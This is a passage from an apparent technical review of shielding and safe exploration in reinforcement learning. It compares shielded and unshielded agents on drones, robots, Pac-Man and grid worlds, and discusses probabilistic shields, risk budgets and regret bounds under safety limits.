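Random replacement scored worse than a fail-safe controller with continuous PPO (−0.39 against −0.27), but better with discrete PPO (−0.13 against −0.34). With discrete PPO, the fail-safe controller still made 41 per cent of the decisions after training. Because the controller is designed to keep the drone safe, the drone may hover less accurately when it intervenes so often.

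A penalty for each intervention largely fixed this problem. Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward whenever the agent proposed an action that the shield had to change. With discrete PPO and the fail-safe controller, the intervention rate fell from 41 to 1 per cent and the score rose from −0.34 to −0.19. With projection, the rate fell from 46 to 2 per cent and the score rose to −0.24. (These scores leave out the penalty itself.)

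The dock robot shows why this works. When the shield turns "accelerate" into "brake", proposing either action earns the same reward, so the robot has no incentive to stop proposing "accelerate", even if "hold speed" would have been certified and better. With a penalty, "accelerate" becomes the worst of the three proposals. The robot then learns to choose among the certified actions itself instead of relying on the shield's substitute.

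Averaged over the five algorithms, shielded agents with the penalty earned higher returns during training than unshielded agents, whether the shield used replacement or projection. They had fewer actions to explore and never violated the safety constraints. On the drone task, however, the average unshielded agent performed poorly. Only one unshielded agent in the table could hover, and the best penalised agent matched its return but did not exceed it.

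The penalty did not help every combination. With TD3 and random replacement, the score went from −0.19 to −0.21, and with continuous PPO and projection from −0.31 to −0.33. Both changes are well within the noise. In the 15 by 9 grid of Alshiekh and colleagues, agents with a penalty missed the optimal path. The drone has to hover at its target, so it loses nothing by staying away from the edge of the safe region. The grid robot has to get past walls and a moving obstacle and may need to go close to them, so a penalty for every correction could push it onto a longer route. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other environments may need more careful tuning of the penalty, or that the agent may find ways to exploit it.

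The score also depended greatly on whether the agent learned from the action it proposed or the one executed. For discrete PPO, which assumes its data come from its own policy, learning from the executed action under random replacement lowered the score from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the intervention rate from 2 to 82 per cent. This drop in score was larger than the drop from switching from the best to the worst kind of shield.

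### Robots, vehicles and power systems

*SAGE* (2026) studies human–robot collaboration in a task where a team of robots carries a load. The robots' safety filter uses a control barrier function, which measures the margin to a violation and limits how fast that margin can shrink. Adding the filter to a standard learning algorithm cut the number of steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent, a loss of about one in eight successes.

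Most of that loss came from how the robots learned. When the experimenters kept the filter but changed the training, the success rate rose to 71.0 per cent, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand. The robots also dropped their load in 20.8 per cent of cases, compared with 37.4 per cent under the filter and the original training. Even with the filter, they did better than the original unshielded team. A fair comparison would also give the unshielded team the new training, which might have raised its success rate too.

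*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) found a larger loss when it compared three shields with two unshielded algorithms that only limit or penalise violations. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, all three shields and one of the unshielded algorithms, CPO, earned a return of 200 with no violations. In a second version of the task, the shields again prevented every violation but earned 30.7, 43.2 and 65.1. CPO earned 152.0 and was safe with probability 0.98, while the other unshielded algorithm, PPO-Lag, earned 171.0 and was safe with probability 0.81.

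The best shield earned 57 per cent less than CPO but removed a 2 per cent chance of a violation. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, the shield is worth having only if a violation does more damage than about 4,300 units of return, or nearly 29 times what CPO earns in an episode. This threshold depends heavily on the alternative to the shield. Compared with PPO-Lag, which is much less safe, it is only about 560 units.

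The proposed shield in that comparison switches to a backup controller when the agent's action is too risky. It learns the dynamics from data, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The experimenters conclude that its performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the safe region the checker can verify. In a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened on every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying healthy, but the task also rewards forward speed.

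In other robot experiments, it is less clear whether the shield reduced performance. *CarryOn* (2026) added a shield to π0.5, a general-purpose model that controls robot arms. Even after the model had been trained on safe demonstrations, 52.6 per cent of episodes included a violation. The shield cut this to 6.1 per cent. The share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a violation barely changed, from 25.3 per cent without the shield to 25.6 per cent with it.

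On this measure, the shield did not reduce performance. But it follows from the figures that the share of episodes with neither a violation nor a success rose from 22.1 to 68.3 per cent. So in most of the episodes where the shield prevented a violation, the robot also failed to finish its task. If many of the unshielded robot's unsafe episodes ended in success, it had a higher total success rate than the shielded robot, and a deployer who counted every finished task would see a large loss. The shield clearly helped the original model, which had not had the safety training. Violations fell from 71.1 to 22.7 per cent of episodes, while successes without a violation rose from 6.7 to 14.6 per cent.

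Collisions or violations remained in both *SAGE* and *CarryOn*, so neither filter achieved a hard guarantee. A shield strict enough to remove the remaining violations might have reduced return more.

*ContactRL* (2025) studies a robot that deliberately touches people as part of its work. A shield limits the robot's kinetic energy by slowing movements that the agent commands at too high a speed. It keeps their direction, so the robot still heads for the right place. The paper reports that this sometimes makes the approach take longer and calls the effect minimal, but gives no figure.

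The results for driving are encouraging but come from simple situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021) tested two shields in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had to drive straight along an empty lane, and then along a straight road with other vehicles. One shield predicted the result of each action, and the other kept the agent's actions within a range around those of a known safe policy. The shielded agents had no collisions during or after training, and they drove about as efficiently as the unshielded agent or better. However, these tests gave the shields few chances to reduce efficiency, because a straight road has no junctions where a cautious car might wait too long.

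The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes a driving study by Wang (2022) in which an agent with a masking shield reached the goal less often than one with a projection shield. The masked agent could choose between only three actions, which may explain the difference. The survey also describes a study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) that tested two replacement shields for managing energy supplies. Agents with either shield performed better than the unshielded agent at the start of training. The shield that used a fail-safe controller did better than the one that used random replacement.

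### What separates the gains from the losses

The table sorts the main results by how the return or success rate changed. Where the experimenters published only curves, it describes the outcome in words.

| Change | Task | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Simulated car | Still crashing at the end | Faster learning, no crashes |
| Gain | Grid with a hostile robot, threshold 0 | Reward stays low | Quickly learns to reach the goal |
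| Gain | Drone, SAC, random replacement | −0.88 | −0.15 |
| Gain | Robot arm, original model | 6.7% safe successes | 14.6% |
| No change | Water tank | Optimal policy | Optimal policy, sooner |
| No change | Evade | Little reward | Slightly more |
| No change | Drone, discrete PPO, random replacement | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| No change | Robot arm, safety-trained model | 25.3% safe successes | 25.6% |
| Loss | Refuel, very short episodes | Often reaches the goal | Never reaches it |
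| Loss | Drone, discrete PPO, projection | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Loss | Robots carrying a load | 67.3% success | 59.3% |
| Loss | Pole on a cart, second version | 152.0 (CPO) | 65.1 (best shield) |

The gains mostly come from tasks that the unshielded agent failed to learn, often because the reward was sparse. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this connection more directly, with agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. When the dataset was small, the shielded agents did better because the unshielded ones could not estimate the value of their actions accurately. With larger datasets, the two performed equally well. A deployer with plenty of training data should therefore not expect a shield to raise performance, even if it did so in a published experiment with little data.

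Shielded agents have less return to lose when the reward already discourages violations. If a crash ends the episode or carries a penalty as large as the reward for success, the best unshielded policy is already nearly safe. Shielding is more likely to reduce return when unsafe behaviour is usually rewarded and episodes are short, as in Refuel.

A coarse shield reduces return only when it blocks the routes the agent needs. In the grid with the hostile robot, the agent could find other routes despite a very pessimistic shield. In the second pole-balancing task, the shields were too restrictive for the agent to do well, and more training alone would not help if the checker could verify only a small region. The drone and the load-carrying robots had a different problem, which better training largely solved without changing what the shield allowed.

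These experiments probably understate how much return agents would lose to shielding in practice. The tasks are small, because someone has to build a safety model of each one and the checker has to search it. The six partially observable tasks have between 37 and 5,976 states, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their software is limited to small state spaces. In most of the studies, the researchers were also testing a shield they had designed themselves, so they had little reason to make the unshielded agent as strong as possible. In the study of the six partially observable tasks, for instance, the researchers mostly used default settings for their learning algorithms and did not tune them for each task. This objection applies less to the comparison by Krasowski and colleagues, who proposed masking for continuous actions but report that the simpler method, replacement, did better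 on average.

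## What is lost when a small probability of harm is allowed?

A shield that allows no risk blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a fall just as it blocks one that makes a fall certain. If the wind on the dock could push the robot any distance, however rarely, every position would carry some risk and the shield could not certify any action as safe. Even when some actions are risk-free, there may be very few. In the slippery corridor, for example, the classical shield allowed 2 per cent of the agent's proposals.

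Allowing a small probability of harm lets an agent take useful actions that a ban on all risk would rule out. On the dock, route A has a return of 89 but ends in a fall once in a hundred runs, while the best route with no falls has a return of 82. The robot can always take route A if the probability of a fall may be as high as 0.01. If the limit is 0.005, it can take route A on half its runs and the safe route on the other half, for an average return of 85.5. Each 0.001 of permitted risk therefore adds 0.7 units of return, which is worthwhile only if a fall does less than 700 units of damage.

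This calculation assumes that the shield can hold the agent to exactly the chosen bound, which is much harder for a bound of 0.005 than for a bound of zero.

### A threshold for each action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. For every action a, they compute v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If v* is the smallest of these values, the shield allows a when

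δ · v(a) ≤ v*.

Suppose braking carries a risk of 0.01, holding speed 0.015 and accelerating 0.05. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, so it blocks only accelerating. It allows only braking when δ is 1 and blocks nothing when δ is 0. Because the shield judges each action relative to the safest one available, it always allows at least one action, even when every action is dangerous.

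If the safest action carries no risk, v* is zero, and the shield blocks every risky action unless δ is zero. For this reason, Heck and colleagues found that the shield behaved just like a zero-risk shield in all their test tasks, so they also tested a version that adds a fixed allowance instead of multiplying.

Jansen and colleagues tested their rule on Pac-Man. They first learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move, then calculated the risk of each of the player's moves over the next ten steps. The player earns 10 points per dot, loses 1 per step, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

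| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the smallest maze, 800 of the 895 extra points come from surviving more often, which raised the win rate from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, a ghost still caught Pac-Man in almost every episode, but the shield kept Pac-Man alive long enough to collect many more dots. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling it.

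In the second task, a fork-lift truck collects packages in a warehouse and takes them to an exit. The truck gains 500 for delivering everything and loses 500 in a collision. The experimenters applied the shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest. The average score rose from −186 with no shield to −28 with two shielded crossings, 303 with four and 420 with eight. The share of episodes in which the truck delivered everything rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference.

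These are large gains over a weak baseline. The learner used only a few hand-written features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and the scores come from early training. Jansen and colleagues did not run a zero-risk shield on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much tolerating risk increased the return. When the agent stopped making progress, their shield could also loosen itself by lowering δ until progress resumed.

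*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) tested a shield on a simulated hopping robot. The shield switches to a backup policy when a learned estimate of the robot's prospects crosses a chosen threshold. Under the weakest of three disturbances, the robot succeeded in an average of 99.1 of 100 trials with the shield and 97.1 without it. Under the strongest, it succeeded in 91.0 with the shield and 83.1 without it. The threshold does not guarantee safety, because the estimate is learned and not proven. The experiment counted successes and did not measure forward speed, which the original policy had learned to maximise.

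### Why small risks add up

A threshold for single actions does not limit the risk of a whole run. If the shield allows a 1 per cent chance of harm on each step, the probability of harm over 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can play safe or take a gamble that adds an immediate 10 per cent chance of harm. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of harm.

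| Gambles taken | Total probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| Either one | 0.190 |
| Both | 0.271 |

With a bound of 0.2, the agent may gamble once but not twice. Judged separately, the two gambles are identical, since each raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.10 to 0.19. A shield that uses only the current state must therefore allow both, which breaks the bound, or block both, which rules out policies that satisfy it. To avoid both errors, the shield has to record whether the agent has already gambled.

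Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that, under their rule, a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They considered judging each action on the assumption that the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. This would give a real guarantee, but it might restrict the agent too much and leave it with no allowed action in some states.

Newer shields can still leave an agent in a state where no action meets the risk limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the risk over a fixed number of future steps. To keep the computation manageable, its shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which may lead to such a state. The shield then allows only actions close to the safest one. For shields that have to learn their probabilities, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*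 (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an entire course of action will finish safely instead of checking one step at a time. In its navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without reducing task performance.

### No shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

Remembering past gambles solves the three-stage example, but Heck and colleagues prove that no amount of memory is enough in general. They ask for two properties:

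- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of harm behind the shield stays within the bound.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy already stays within the bound by itself, the shield never changes its actions.

The counterexample has five states, which we can picture as a start, a left room, a right room, a harmless ending and a harmful one. From the start, the agent moves at random to one of the two rooms, with equal probability. In each room it can take a cautious action, which leads to the harmless ending, or a risky one, which always leads to the harmful ending. The bound on the probability of harm is 0.5.

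| Action in left room | Action in right room | Probability of harm | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Cautious | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cautious | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

Now suppose that some shield had both properties.

1. The agent arrives in the left room and proposes the risky action. The shield knows how the agent got there, but not what it would have done in the right room.
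2. The agent may be one that would have been cautious on the right. Its policy is then within the bound, so strong permissiveness requires the shield to allow the risky action.
3. By the same reasoning, the shield must allow the risky action in the right room.
4. But then it also allows both risky actions of an agent that takes the risk in either room. That agent always comes to harm, so the shield is not strongly safe.

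The same argument works for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, once the probabilities in the example are adjusted. The difficulty arises because the bound applies to the agent's behavior across all possible runs, while the shield observes only one of them.

This difficulty disappears when the bound is zero, because a risky action in the left room then breaks the bound whatever the agent would have done on the right. The shield can block that action without information about the rest of the policy. With a zero bound, the classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with one that is already safe. Allowing any small positive risk gives the agent more freedom, but no shield can then have both properties.

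The theorem assumes that the shield must work for any agent and cannot inspect its policy. If engineers could determine what the agent would do in every situation, they could compute its total risk before the first run and accept or reject the policy as a whole. This is hard for a large neural network, and the policy keeps changing during training.

### Three ways to compromise

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues construct shields that give up part of one of them.

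The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere it did not go. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it, and intervenes when the total exceeds the extra risk the bound permits. It never interferes with a policy that is within the bound. In the two-room example, however, a risky action in either room adds only 0.5 to the total, so the shield allows risky actions in both rooms, and an agent that takes them in both always comes to harm.

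The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere the agent did not go. It allows a risky action only after the agent has been cautious enough to offset the risk. In the three-stage example, it blocks the first gamble but lets an agent that has skipped the first take the second. In the two-room example, it blocks the risky action in both rooms. The shield always keeps the probability of harm within the bound, but it also rules out many safe policies.

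A saturated shield also keeps every agent within the bound, and it is as permissive as possible in the sense that allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. The two-room example has many such shields. One allows the risky action only on the left, another allows it only on the right, and others allow it on each side with probabilities that add to 1.

Although all of these shields are saturated, the best return an agent can earn under each can differ greatly. Suppose the risky action earns 10 in the left room and 30 in the right, while the cautious action earns nothing. The best policy within the bound takes the risky action only in the right room and earns 15 on average. Under the shield that allows the risky action only in the left room, the agent can earn at most 5 on average. That shield has a certification cost of 10, even though it allows as many actions as the shield with no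 certification cost.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof gives no general method for finding one. Their practical alternative, the offline shield, is built by starting from the classical shield and working through a log of the agent's past behaviour. The method adds each logged choice if the shield would still keep every agent within the bound after allowing it. The offline shield's decisions on the logged choices match those of some saturated shield, but which one depends on the order of the log. A choice of little value that comes early can use up the risk that a better choice would have needed.

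The online shield does the same without a log, extending itself after each episode. It can't safely do this during an episode. If it did, in the two-room example it would allow the risky action in whichever room the agent entered, and an agent that always took it would come to harm in every run.

### How many more actions the agent gets to take

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in the corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. The table shows the share of proposed actions that each shield allowed for their greedy agents, which had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. The three bounds were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in the other tasks.

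| Task | Probability of harm without a shield | Classical shield | Offline shield, lowest bound | Offline shield, middle bound | Offline shield, highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.202 | 0.968 |
| Smaller drone task | 0.240 | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.259 | 0.656 |
| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.743 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.848 | 0.908 |

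At the lowest bounds, the agents gained almost nothing. In the smaller drone task, accepting a 1 per cent chance of harm raised the share of allowed actions by about one percentage point. The large increases came at a bound of 0.2, but in both drone tasks the greedy agent then caused harm as often as the bound allowed, in one run in five, which few operators of delivery drones would accept. In the corridor, the agent's own risk of 0.125 was already below the highest bound, so the shield had very little effect at that bound.

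The gains also depended on the agent. For an agent acting at random in the smaller drone task, the offline shield allowed 72.2 per cent of actions at every bound, the same as the classical shield. A random agent seldom repeats the same sequence of moves, which probably explains why a log of its past runs helped so little. A simpler shield that considers only the current state allowed 81.2 per cent at a bound of 0.2, but it did worse than the offline shield for the greedy drone agents.

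The other shields show why the guarantee matters. For the greedy agent in the smaller drone task, the optimistic shield allowed 59 per cent of actions at a bound of 0.01, but the probability of harm was 0.161. The pessimistic shield kept to the bound but allowed no more actions than the classical shield. The rule with a fixed allowance for each action was erratic. In power management, it allowed every action, leaving the risk of harm at 0.479 even when the bound was 0.01.

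Computation was not much of an obstacle in tasks of this size. The offline shield handled 1,600 to 2,300 queries per second, only somewhat slower than the classical one. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer, because it has more history to process. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from about 700 queries per second with 50-step episodes to about 300 with 200-step episodes.

All these percentages are shares of actions over the first 50 steps, not returns. Heck and colleagues do not report how much reward the shielded agents collected. A single blocked action, like the one at the staircase in the earlier example, can matter more than all the newly allowed ones.

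### Giving the agent a risk budget

A shield only needs to keep the best safe policy available to the agent trained behind it, and can block other safe policies. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a method that does this by making the agent specify in advance where it will take its risks.

They add a number q to the state, the highest probability of harm that the agent may still run from there on. At the start, q equals the bound. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new budget to each state it might land in, subject to two conditions:

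- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each landing state, must not exceed q.
- No state may get a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it. For a harmful state, that is 1.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the right room and 0 to the left, which averages 0.5. It can then take the risky action if chance sends it right, but must be cautious if chance sends it left. It could also assign 0 to the right and 1 to the left, or 0.5 to each, but never 1 to both. With the rewards above, a learning agent would learn that taking the risk gains more in the right room and would earn the full 15.

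The budget also stops the agent from taking both gambles in the three-stage example. The agent starts with a budget of 0.2. The first gamble uses 0.1 for the immediate chance of harm, which leaves at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for the next stage. The second gamble needs 0.19, so the agent can't take it. An agent that skips the first gamble keeps its 0.2 and can take the second.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this extended problem stays within the bound, including during training. They also prove that the best of these policies achieves the same return as the best safe policy in the original problem, provided that the lowest achievable risks are exact. In practice they slightly overestimate these risks, because an underestimate could break the guarantee. As long as some policy stays strictly below the bound, the return approaches the optimum as the overestimation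 shrinks, so the certification cost can be brought as close to zero as the designer likes.

The proofs require a finite environment and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. The shield can ignore the rest, which helped in the largest test, a Pac-Man game with one ghost. The shield ignored the coins in that game, but its safety model still had more than 100,000 states.

In four grid worlds with bounds of 0.01 or 0.05, the shielded agent reached a return at or near the maximum of 1. Two standard algorithms that limit violations through training alone, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, appeared to learn the constraint but failed to optimise the reward. In most tasks, the shielded agent learned only slightly more slowly than the unshielded one. The exceptions were two grids in which the agent must reach the far side of a lava field. The unshielded agent learned almost immediately to walk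 straight ahead, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the bridge or the way around.

These grids are a favourable test because reaching the goal earns 1 however long the route is, so a safe detour doesn't lower the reported return. In a media-streaming task, safety and reward do conflict. The agent loses a point whenever its data buffer is empty, but the probability that it uses the fast download rate on more than half of the 40 steps must be at most 0.001. Its return improved during training and levelled off below zero. There is no figure for the best safe policy, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the specification and how much from learning.

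### Budgets without a known model

*ProSh* extends the method to environments whose probabilities are unknown. It replaces the computed risks with a learned estimate of future cost and limits the expected cost instead of the probability of harm. In its introductory example, the best policy under a cost limit of 0.5 takes a risky option half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A classical shield would block that option altogether.

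The guarantee is only as good as the estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 can therefore add as much as 2 to the expected cost. The optimality result mentioned earlier is also narrower than the one for known models, since it holds only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome. Splitting a budget between several possible outcomes, as in the two-room example, is exactly the case that it leaves out.

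The experiments compared *ProSh* with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, and the results are plotted as curves. In the task of making a two-legged "cheetah" run under a speed limit, the *ProSh* agent stayed within its cost limit and earned more reward than three of the other algorithms and about as much as a fourth. With a hopping robot, PPO-Saute, another safe method, earned the most. In two tasks of circling inside a boundary, the algorithms that matched or slightly exceeded *ProSh*'s reward broke the cost limit.

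The clearest loss came when a simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. CPO and another competing method, FOCOPS, got more reward than the *ProSh* agent but kept exceeding the cost limit. PPO-Saute, which tries to keep every run within the limit rather than just the average, stayed safe but got very little reward. The same pattern appeared with a car-like robot, although CPO and FOCOPS outperformed the *ProSh* agent only slightly. Much of the reward in these tasks may therefore depend on allowing some runs to exceed the limit as long as others stay well under it.

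### Why the budget does not contradict the theorem

In a 2026 paper on robust shielding, which deals with uncertain probabilities, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This sounds like the combination that Heck and colleagues showed to be impossible.

The 2025 construction shows how both kinds of result can be true. Every safe policy has a counterpart in the extended problem, in which the agent gives each state a budget equal to the risk it will run there. The shield can identify the policy as safe because the agent specifies its plans for both rooms before one is chosen at random. The shield in the theorem lacks this information and must assess an arbitrary agent using only its actions in a single run.

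The difference matters when adding a shield to an existing agent. Such an agent proposes actions but no budgets, so the theorem applies and the shield will either let some unsafe agents through or interfere with some safe ones. To avoid this, engineers have to train the agent with the budget as part of its state and its actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that this larger problem may be slower to learn. The method can bring the performance lost to certification close to zero, but slower learning may offset part of that gain.

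## What does safe exploration cost while the agent is still learning?

In most experiments so far, the shield used a safety model written in advance. An agent without one has to learn which actions are safe, but trying them may be unsafe. It has to start from behaviour it already knows to be safe and add actions as it gathers evidence that they are safe. Until it can certify an action, it loses any reward that action would have earned. This loss adds to the certification cost and usually shrinks as the agent learns, but it may never reach zero.

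### How a safe explorer widens its range

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives examples of both outcomes in small grid worlds. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the explorer at first considers all five equally likely. It can drop down a cliff of any height but can climb only one level at a time, so it risks dropping into a pit and being unable to get out. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the squares around it.

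Moldovan and Abbeel call exploration safe at level δ if the agent, whenever someone recalls it, can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. Most exploration methods have no such condition. They assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which would make every mistake recoverable.

In one grid, a move to the south-east looks unsafe at first because the safe explorer knows of no way back. It explores elsewhere, finds a return path and then makes the move, enlarging its certified region without taking a risk. In the same grid, an explorer with no safety condition, which always heads for the squares that reveal most, gets stuck on its third move.

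In another grid, most of what the explorer could discover lies to the east, and the way back crosses a square of unknown height. One of the five possible heights would block the return, so going east is safe with probability 0.8. At δ = 1 the explorer never goes east. It apparently cannot learn the height from the squares it is willing to visit, so more time would not help.

Finding exactly which policies are safe at level δ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easy to check. In this grid, it raises the estimated probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4, so the explorer goes east only if δ is below 0.6. Even an explorer that accepts a 20 per cent risk of being stranded would therefore stay in the west.

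They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

| Required probability of a way home | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
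| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious restricted rover learned more than twice as much. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. Among the restricted rovers, lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 gained 28,295 units of information but allowed up to 28 more strandings per hundred missions. By the break-even calculation used earlier, that is worthwhile only if losing a rover is equivalent to losing less than about 101,000 units, nearly three times what the boldest restricted rover learned. The true break-even point is probably higher, because the method overstates the risk and the real difference in strandings would be smaller.

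The rover also had to allow for its own uncertainty about the terrain. When it planned as if its average beliefs were correct, it did as badly as the unrestricted rover, even with δ at 0.98.

### Regret and the safety gap

Theorists usually measure the performance lost during learning by regret, which is the reward the best safe action would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, summed over all rounds. Because the baseline is the best safe action, regret combines the certification and learning costs but excludes the specification cost.

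Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, analyse regret in a bandit problem, which is simpler than a Markov decision process because actions have no later consequences. In each round the agent chooses an action and receives a reward and a cost. For a doctor choosing treatments, the reward could be relief and the cost could be side effects. A list of d numbers describes each action, such as the doses of d drugs. The average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these numbers, but the agent doesn't know the weights and sees only noisy outcomes. With high probability, the agent must keep the average cost of its chosen action within a limit τ in every round, including the first.

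No agent could meet this condition in the first round without some prior knowledge, so Pacchiano and colleagues give it a baseline action known to be safe, with reward r0 and cost c0. The safety gap, τ − c0, is how far the baseline's cost falls below the limit τ.

The agent uses this room to experiment. Suppose the baseline treatment has almost no side effects, the limit is 0.1, and an untried treatment could have a cost as high as 1 at full strength. The agent can safely move a tenth of the way from the baseline towards the new treatment. Since effects are proportional to doses, the result also tells it something about the full dose. In each round, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues does the following:

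1. It computes the highest cost for each action that is consistent with the data, and keeps the actions for which this is within the limit. The baseline always qualifies.
2. Among these, it chooses the action with the highest reward that is consistent with the data.
3. It observes the outcome and updates its estimates.

The pessimistic first step keeps the agent safe, and the optimistic second step makes it explore. If trying one action revealed nothing about the others, the agent could never leave the baseline, because it would have no evidence about any other action until it tried it.

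### When the gap is small

Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound that no algorithm can escape. For any algorithm, there is some problem of this kind on which its regret over T rounds is, up to constants, at least the larger of

d√T and (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)².

The first term is the loss from learning without any safety limit, and the second is the loss that the limit adds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the baseline can lose at most 1 − r0 per round.

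The gap is squared because the noise stays the same while the effect shrinks. An agent that can move only a tenth of the way towards a new treatment sees a tenth of its effect, so it needs 100 times as many observations to measure that effect with the same relative precision. With a gap of 0.02, it can move only a fiftieth of the way and needs 2,500 times as many. While it collects them, it earns little more than the baseline.

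Take d = 5, T = 10,000 and r0 = 0.5. The first term is then 5 × 100 = 500, whatever the gap.

| Safety gap | Learning term | Safety term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.032 | 500 | about 500 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 5,000 |

Below a gap of about 0.032, the safety term is the larger of the two. An agent that always used the baseline would lose at most 0.5 per round, or 5,000 in total. At a gap of 0.01, the safety term is as large as that total, so in the worst case a safe learner may do no better than an agent that never tries anything new.

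The theorem's constants change these figures. They divide the learning term by about 59 and the safety term by 21, so as the gap shrinks, the safety term becomes the larger of the two sooner, at a gap of about 0.053. The guaranteed minimum regret is also much smaller, about 8.5 at a gap of 0.1 and 60 at a gap of 0.02. For the gap of 0.02, the proof requires at least 54,000 rounds. The table therefore shows how the two terms scale, not how much regret an agent would have after 10,000 rounds.

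The safety term does not depend on T, which suggests a one-off price. At a gap of 0.02, the learning term catches up after 62,500 rounds and is larger from then on. But the algorithm's own guarantee is less encouraging. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

(1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) · d√T,

so here the gap multiplies the whole cost of learning, by 6 at a gap of 0.1 and by 26 at 0.02. In the second case the bound is 13,000 after 10,000 rounds, which is worse than the 5,000 from never leaving the baseline. It beats the baseline only after about 68,000 rounds. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two bounds, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared gap in the lower bound is the best possible.

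Further simulations used ten-dimensional actions and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The baseline had zero cost, so the gap equaled the limit. The algorithm stayed within the limit, and learning became harder as the limit fell.

### When safe exploration adds almost nothing

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, by Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), seems to contradict this. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must produce a nearly optimal policy from what it has learned. Sample complexity is the number of episodes the exploration takes.

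This time the agent's safe baseline is a whole policy. The agent first runs the baseline until it can predict the baseline's cost well enough. Then, from the set of policies whose estimated cost plus a margin for error is within the limit, it runs the one for which its model's predictions are most uncertain. It repeats this step until little uncertainty remains about any policy in the set.

For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the best known methods without a safety limit need about HS²A/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return. If only the exploration has to be safe, Huang and colleagues need about

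(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

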